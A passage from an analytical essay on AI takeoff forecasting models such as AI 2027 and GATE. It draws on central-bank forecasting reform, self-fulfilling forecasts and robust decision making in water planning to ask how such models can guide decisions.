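The forecasting row has a different problem, because the AI Futures Model has two aims that can conflict. If accuracy is the only aim, the model should include an extra equation only if it improves the predictions. But the model is also meant to explain how AI research will change, which is a good reason to keep some equations that don't improve them. The Bank of England avoids this conflict by using statistical models for the first two quarters of a forecast, where they tend to be more accurate, and COMPASS for the rest of the three years. AI forecasters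 could similarly extend trends to predict next year's revenue and test scores, and use a model of research only for the period when AI is doing most of it.

The core row may stay empty for a long time. Equitable Growth's *There Is an Old Joke About Economists, Keys, and Lampposts*, a reply to Blanchard, argues that nobody can yet write a workable core model with all the features it would need, so economists should stop building DSGE models and make do with the other four classes. AI modellers are in a similar position. Most use some version of the research equation, but they disagree about whether experiments need more chips, a question a core model would have to settle.

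### What Bernanke told the Bank of England

After the inflation errors, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other central banks and private forecasters had lost a similar amount of accuracy. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those years. His most serious criticism was of the Bank's tools. Some of the software was out of date, COMPASS had significant shortcomings, and years of makeshift repairs had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to produce alternative scenarios.

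He also criticised the habit of building each forecast by making small changes to the last one, because this can hide changes in the economy. Human judgement can hide them too, if forecasters keep correcting a model's output without asking why it needs correcting.

The Bank's main forecast was conditional, sometimes on assumptions that its own policymakers probably did not believe. By convention it used the interest rates implied by financial markets and the policies the government had announced. In February 2021 it therefore projected high unemployment, assuming that the government's pandemic wage subsidies were about to end, although an extension was widely expected. In August 2022 it projected a long recession, assuming that the government would do nothing about household energy bills. The Bank stated these assumptions clearly, but Bernanke warned that its reputation suffers anyway when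 such a forecast turns out wrong. Epoch takes the same risk when it publishes GATE's default results, even though it says they are not its own forecast.

The Bank had long shown uncertainty with fan charts, in which bands of colour widen around the central forecast to cover the range of possible outcomes. Bernanke advised it to drop them. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not state more directly, and attracted little public attention. He suggested that the Bank instead publish its record of past errors and explain the main risks.

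He also wanted the Bank to publish selected scenarios alongside the central forecast. A scenario could compare two interest-rate policies, show the damage from a particular shock, or test whether a policy would still work if the Bank were wrong about how the economy behaves. Staff could also rerun an old forecast with the correct inputs to see how much of the error came from the model. All four uses would suit takeoff models, but their developers have so far concentrated on the last.

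The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations on the day he published them. Its policy committee has since stopped calling the central forecast its "best collective judgement" and describes it as a reasonable baseline. The review also led to the January 2026 evaluation of past errors. After war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, the Bank went further than Bernanke had advised and published three scenarios with no central forecast in its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April.

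Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, accepts that the Bank may sometimes choose not to publish a central forecast, but warns against neglecting it. *Central reservations* argues that every scenario is a departure from some baseline, so the baseline exists whether or not the Bank publishes it. If the Bank does not say what it thinks is most likely, other people will guess, and if it publishes three scenarios, many will wrongly assume that the middle one is the forecast.

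Taylor also found the three scenarios hard to interpret, because they changed two things at once. The scenario with the largest rise in energy prices also had the strongest knock-on effects on wages and other prices. He published all nine combinations, which showed that energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year and that the knock-on effects mattered mainly in the second and third. Comparing an "aggressive" takeoff scenario with a "conservative" one is difficult for the same reason if every input differs between them.

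But Taylor would change the old central forecast before bringing it back. It used market interest rates that were higher than most people expected. In COMPASS, rates that high would have pulled inflation below the 2% target, so to publish a forecast near 2%, the forecasters had to offset them by assuming a surge in demand that nobody had any particular reason to expect. The surge never came, and the forecasts were wrong in the same direction from February 2025 to February 2026.

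The central projection has since returned. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presents it alongside two scenarios, one with a further jump in energy prices and one with weaker demand, and uses simple policy rules to illustrate how interest rates might respond in each. This seems better than a single forecast or scenarios alone, because readers learn what the Bank expects, what might go differently and how it would probably respond. AI forecasters could publish a central forecast and alternative scenarios, but they don't set policy, so governments and companies would have to explain how they would respond.

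### Forecasts that change the future

The Lucas critique concerns how people respond to a policy, but they can also respond to the forecast itself. Social scientists call a forecast or model performative when publishing it changes what it describes. Central banks rely on this. If workers and companies believe the Bank of England's forecast that inflation will return to 2%, they ask for smaller pay and price rises, which helps to make the forecast come true. A forecast can also make its own outcome less likely. Some of a candidate's supporters may stay at home, for example, if they believe a forecast that the candidate is certain to win an election.

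Saffron Huang, who researches the societal effects of AI at Anthropic, raised this objection to AI 2027 soon after it came out. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica of the online magazine Reboot, she argues that the scenario's smooth story and its authors' forecasting credentials make one future look almost inevitable. The authors said they hoped it would not happen, but Huang complained that few people would read the note where they said so. She wanted them to show where people could still change the outcome. The scenario has one such moment, when a committee votes on whether to slow down, but she found it bleak that everything should depend on a couple of votes.

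Her example of a self-fulfilling forecast is venture capital, where investors hear that a technology will win and fund it, and it wins because of the funding. Jessica adds an example from the Cold War, in which a government that assumes its rival wants to escalate interprets everything the rival does as escalation, and then causes some by responding. The same reasoning applies to AI 2027, which describes a race between the United States and China, because an official who finishes the scenario convinced that China will race has a reason to race first.

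Huang also reports Daniel Kokotajlo's reply. Kokotajlo said that he and his colleagues did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish policy recommendations later, and thought these would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. They also preferred a broad public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. In effect, this treats the scenario as a warning, issued in the hope that it will turn out to be wrong. Huang thought that Kokotajlo underrated his influence and asked why they had not waited until the recommendations were ready.

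Waiting to see whether the scenario comes true would not settle the argument. Suppose a superhuman coder would arrive in ten years if nobody published a forecast, and a famous forecast gives four years.

| How people respond to the forecast | Actual arrival |
|---|---|
| They ignore it | 10 years |
| They race, and cut the wait by half of the predicted difference | 7 years |
| They race, and cut the wait by all of it | 4 years |
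| They slow down, and lengthen the wait by half of it | 13 years |

In the second row, the coder arrives three years later than forecast, so critics would say that the forecast was too alarming. Yet the forecast made the coder arrive three years earlier than it otherwise would have, which is the harm that Huang fears. A late arrival also does not prove that the warning worked, because the first row looks much the same to someone who does not know that the wait would have been ten years anyway.

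The best evidence would be records of why companies and governments made particular decisions after reading AI 2027. If officials who cited it mostly argued for outrunning China, that would support Huang, and if they mostly argued for limits or for talks with China, Kokotajlo. Spending on AI is weaker evidence because it was already rising fast. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, three months before the scenario appeared.

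Researchers could run a comparatively cheap experiment. They would give some people the scenario alone, others the scenario with policy recommendations, and others an unrelated article, then ask everyone whether their country should speed up or slow down AI development and whether they could do anything about it. If the first group turned out keener to race or more resigned than the second, publication should have waited, as Huang suggested. The participants would have to include officials, investors and staff at AI companies, because a sample of the general public would leave out the people who would run a race.

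## Making decisions with an unreliable model

Someone deciding whether to prepare for fast AI progress needs to know only whether its probability is high enough to justify the cost, not the exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and saves 10 if AI advances fast, but saves nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected saving is 10p, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above 10%.

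Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is 15% or higher, but not if it is 5%. Two models that put the risk at 15% and 60% would justify the same decision, while two that put it at 5% and 15% would justify opposite ones, even though their estimates are much closer together.

Errors in the AI 2027 timelines model mattered for some decisions and not for others. With Lifland's inputs, corrections to the model's simpler method cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A precaution with a 10% threshold, meaning it is worth taking if the chance is above 10%, was justified under either estimate. The corrections would have changed the choice only for precautions with a threshold between 30% and 55%, such as one that costs $4 for every $10 of losses it would prevent.

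A person can also act on a model without trusting it much. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 30% chance that the corrected model, which gives a 30% probability of a superhuman coder by 2027, is sound. Without the model, they would put that probability at 2%. Their overall probability is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2%, or 10.4%, which is just enough to justify the precaution. If they would otherwise have said zero, the result is 9%, which is too low, so the decision still depends on what they believed before they saw the model.

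The saving of 10 matters as much as the probability, and it has to come from another source because takeoff models have no term for harm. If the precaution would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 20%, and the models that give 15% and 60% no longer support the same decision. Someone who claims that the loss would be 1,000 can justify the same precaution at a probability of 0.1%. People who already want a policy can therefore argue for it by exaggerating the loss, even if they accept a low probability.

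When the defensible probabilities fall on both sides of the threshold, a better measurement may be worth getting. If none is available in time, setting the forecast aside can be better. Thompson and Smith describe work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that takes up to 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. Weather models can predict a heatwave in Pakistan several days ahead, early enough for the charities to help people at risk. For other disasters, even the best available forecast may contain almost no information. The charities then do better to decide on social, economic and practical grounds, because using the forecast would only slow them down.

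### Robust decision making

In 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. While it sailed, sceptics at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight. The sceptics wondered what insights were worth from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

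Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed a method called robust decision making, which grew partly out of this argument. As Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains, it is meant to produce better decisions, not better predictions. It has four main steps:

1. The people involved agree on their goals and list the possible plans, the things they are unsure about and the models that connect the two.
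2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Analysts use statistical software to find the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it works.
4. The people involved weigh the plans' costs and weaknesses, revise the plans to deal with the failures, and test them again.

In robust decision making, analysts start with the plans and look for what would make each one fail. People who disagree about the future can often do this together, whereas a conventional analysis requires agreed probabilities to rank the plans.

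The formula for the wait until AI can do every task, W = (R − C) / k, is enough to try the method. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a government adopts a plan that takes eight years to complete and fails if the wait is shorter. With Epoch's default of half a power of ten of compute growth a year, the plan fails only if the compute requirement R is below 29.7, which is outside Epoch's range of 33 to 41. If compute grows tenfold every year, the plan fails if R is below 33.7, which is inside the range. At Epoch's lowest value for R, it fails if compute grows more than about eightfold a year. The government can now see that the plan is vulnerable to very fast compute growth combined with a low requirement, without giving a probability to either.

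That result depends on the formula, so the government should also try other equations. A plan that looks safe under one set can have almost no margin under another. In GATE, for example, full automation comes in 2034, only about a year after the plan would be finished.

As with other simulations, the share of futures in which a plan works is not the probability that the plan will work, because analysts could lower the share by adding difficult futures. Analysts can define robustness in several ways, such as the best result in the worst case or an acceptable result in the most futures, and the same plans can rank differently depending on the definition.

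The method can still produce useful comparisons from a model that forecasts very poorly. In an early study, Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for cleaner technology, using 30 uncertain inputs and 1,611 futures. Every future matched growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

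The combination did better than the tax alone unless new technology spread easily without help or climate change did little damage, and in those cases it was only slightly worse. The analysts then had a computer search untested inputs for a future that contradicted this conclusion, and it found none. This is good evidence about the model, but the search could not have found a mistake in the equations.

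### Lima's water plan

The method has been most useful in planning water supplies. Lima gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year and takes nearly all its water from three river basins. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. SEDAPAL expected demand to rise by about 30% by 2040, but nobody knew how fast the city would grow or whether climate change would increase or reduce the rivers' flow.

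Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, tested the projects in 300 futures with different levels of demand and river flow. They counted a future as a success if Lima could meet at least 90% of its demand 90% of the time. The existing system just managed this with demand at 855 million cubic metres a year. It failed in every future with demand above about 920 million, and SEDAPAL expected demand to reach 1,125 million by 2040.

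Building all 14 projects made the supply reliable in many more futures, but not in those where demand was much higher than expected or the rivers were much lower. Ten of the projects did just as well as the full set and cost about 25% less, saving more than $600 million. One of the other four, a reservoir and treatment plant, reduced the city's supply in dry futures because it took water that an existing part of the system could have used better.

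Kalra and colleagues recommended a schedule of decisions instead of a fixed list of projects. Three projects, costing $794 million, were in all the cheapest sets that worked, so SEDAPAL should start them at once. The next step depended on whether it could build two important but difficult projects. If it could, it would build them and one other, then watch demand and river flow before deciding on four more. Otherwise, it would build a different three and then stop. Adding the rest would make the supply reliable in only one more of the 300 futures, so the money would be better spent on reducing waste and demand.

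Kalra and colleagues report that the study helped SEDAPAL win support from regulators and postpone less urgent projects. They did the work with SEDAPAL, so their account is not independent, and it cannot show whether Lima will have enough water in 2040. But it names projects and gives prices, so people can check how the model changed the plan.

They call the three early projects "no-regret", which is too strong because they compared only projects that add supply. They acknowledged that using water more efficiently might be cheaper than some of these projects. A project that appears in every good plan they considered may still be worse than an option they left out.

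The water model also has a much firmer basis than a takeoff model. Engineers know how much a reservoir holds and where a tunnel leads, and most of the uncertainty was in two quantities that SEDAPAL could keep measuring. An AI version of the study would have to vary the equations as well as the inputs, and its results would deserve less confidence.

### Plans that change when a sign appears

SEDAPAL's plan has triggers, which are observations that prompt a move to the next step. Someone who uses triggers has to recognise which future is happening early enough to respond, but does not have to predict it.

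The US government is now planning this way for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's main dams, expects less water in future, but scientists do not agree on how likely any particular decline is. According to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), earlier plans relied too much on probabilities that did not convey the real risks, which contributed to poor protection against the drought that began in 2000. More than twenty years of research had improved the predictions only slightly.

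For the new plan, the Bureau of Reclamation tested each option in 400 futures. Its preferred option is a ten-year framework with detailed rules that it expects to revise every two years. Officials must consult on further action if they project that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet above sea level, 10 feet above the level at which the dam can no longer produce electricity. But in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs. The testing also did not resolve who should take the cuts, and the preferred option leaves many details for later partly because the seven states that share the river could not agree.

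Choosing when a trigger should go off involves a trade-off. In an earlier study of the Colorado River, plans that responded to milder signs of shortage failed in fewer futures but could cost more, because the money sometimes went to water that nobody ended up needing.

An obvious sign to watch is how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that in August 2026 a government had decided to act once AI had sped up progress at a leading company by a factor of 1.5. The AI Futures Project's forecasts at the time suggested plenty of warning, but by November the project thought the speed-up had already reached 1.7. If its model's new median of February 2027 for AI that can replace the best human researchers is right, a year-long response started in November would be nine months late. An official might also have hesitated over whether the threshold had been reached, because METR's estimate was so uncertain.

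Takeoff models could help a government choose a trigger for its response, even if their dates are wrong. A modeller can record how long each simulated history takes to get from a given speed-up to the milestone. If a response takes a year, the trigger should be a speed-up that usually comes more than a year before the milestone. This still relies on the model's estimate of the time between two events, but not on its date for either. The government could check whether the model had been right about the time between earlier, smaller speed-ups.

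A trigger is also useless if people ignore it. Lempert's early climate study included a carbon tax that rose under fixed rules and fell back in a recession, but did not examine how one legislature could make later ones follow those rules. An AI company that has promised to slow down at a certain point will have the most to lose from keeping its promise when it reaches that point. A government can reduce this problem by choosing a trigger that outsiders can measure and deciding in advance who will judge whether it has been met.

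### The dispute over AI 2027

titotal's technical critique of the AI 2027 model ended with practical advice. If people's plans depend on forecasts of this quality, titotal wrote, the plans are doomed. They should look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI and avoid actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast is mistaken.

Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, praised titotal's critique but disagreed with the advice. Ma argues that inaction is also a bet, since someone who stays in the same job is relying on an unwritten model. Extreme uncertainty, Ma adds, should include a real chance of human-level AI within a lifetime, and most people have done nothing to prepare for that. Ma therefore thinks titotal criticised the few people who may be overreacting and overlooked the many who are underreacting.

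Ma looked for people who had based life decisions on AI 2027 and found some who had moved into AI safety, saved more money, donated money instead of saving it, or put off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. Ma considers these reasonable precautions because none would do irreversible damage if AI takes longer than expected.

This is too generous in one case, since some people who put off having children will find they cannot have them later. The list also shows that a date alone gives little guidance on what to do, since some people responded to the prospect of AI arriving early by saving more and others by saving less. They may all have believed the same forecast but disagreed about what would happen to money afterwards, which the AI 2027 timelines model does not cover.

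Ma's argument about careers in AI policy is harder to answer. Someone who expects human-level AI in a few years might work for a state government or the current administration as soon as possible, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade gaining expertise or doing research that takes a long time to become useful. Someone who tries to do both may do neither well, in which case no plan is robust in titotal's sense.

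The table tests both views with invented payoffs. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | AI comes early | AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early AI | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Prepare for late AI | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| A good compromise | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| A poor compromise | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the good compromise is available, titotal's advice works well. The compromise has the smallest regret and the best average result for any probability of early AI between about 22% and 62%. Someone who believed either the original AI 2027 figure of 55% or the corrected 30% would choose it.

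Now suppose that only the poor compromise is available, as Ma suspects. Preparing for early AI is then best on average if the probability of early AI is above 41%, and preparing for late AI is best if it is below. The poor compromise is never best on average. Even at 41%, it does worse than the other two plans, which both average about 5.3. A very cautious person would still choose it, because it has the smallest regret of the three remaining plans and the best worst-case result. Following robustness rules of this kind can therefore mean choosing a plan that is not best on average at any probability of early AI.

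The model's accuracy matters much more if Ma is right that no good compromise exists than if titotal is right that robust plans exist. Without a compromise, the original 55% would have led people to prepare for early AI, and the corrected 30% would have led them to prepare for late AI. Errors like the ones titotal found would then do more harm, and people would have more reason to demand a better model before they act.

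Unlike an individual, a funder can pay half of its people to prepare for early AI and half to prepare for late AI. With the payoffs above, this achieves 5 if AI comes early and 5.5 if it comes late, which beats the poor compromise in both futures. Ma says both kinds of work are neglected, so returns should not diminish much as a funder adds people to either. The conflict between short and long timelines is therefore worse for someone choosing a career than for a large grant-maker. A government can split its research budget in the same way, but it cannot split the decision whether to limit training runs.

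The real payoffs are unknown. Ma acknowledges that preparing too early could harm AI governance more than preparing too late, for example if policymakers stop listening to people whose warnings did not come true. Ma also points out that a good model takes time to build and test, so people who wait for one may act too late if AI comes early. This is a reason to start with models small enough to check quickly, as Pindyck recommended for climate policy.

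### Who has used these models

There is little published evidence that a takeoff model has changed an important decision by a funder, government or company. Open Philanthropy was the funder most closely involved, since both Cotra and Davidson worked there when they built their models. A grant-maker has more reason to pay for work on AI risk now if it expects transformative AI by 2050 rather than in 2150. But Open Philanthropy had been funding such work for several years before Cotra's report, and there appears to be no public account of a grant that would have gone elsewhere without either model.

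In May 2025, the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. The interview shows that the scenario reached a very senior official, but not that it changed his mind or any policy. Vance could easily have had the same worry about China without reading it.

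The best-documented use by an AI company involves a much narrower kind of model. In 2022, DeepMind used three methods to estimate the best size for a language model trained with a fixed amount of compute. Its largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All three methods implied that training a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters on more text would make better use of the same compute. DeepMind then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

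Epoch later failed to reproduce the constants in the formula used for one of the three methods. The mistake did little harm, because DeepMind only needed to know whether a smaller model would be better, and the other two methods both indicated that it would. DeepMind could also test the answer by training the smaller model. A government using a takeoff model to decide whether to limit training runs cannot try both policies and keep the better one.
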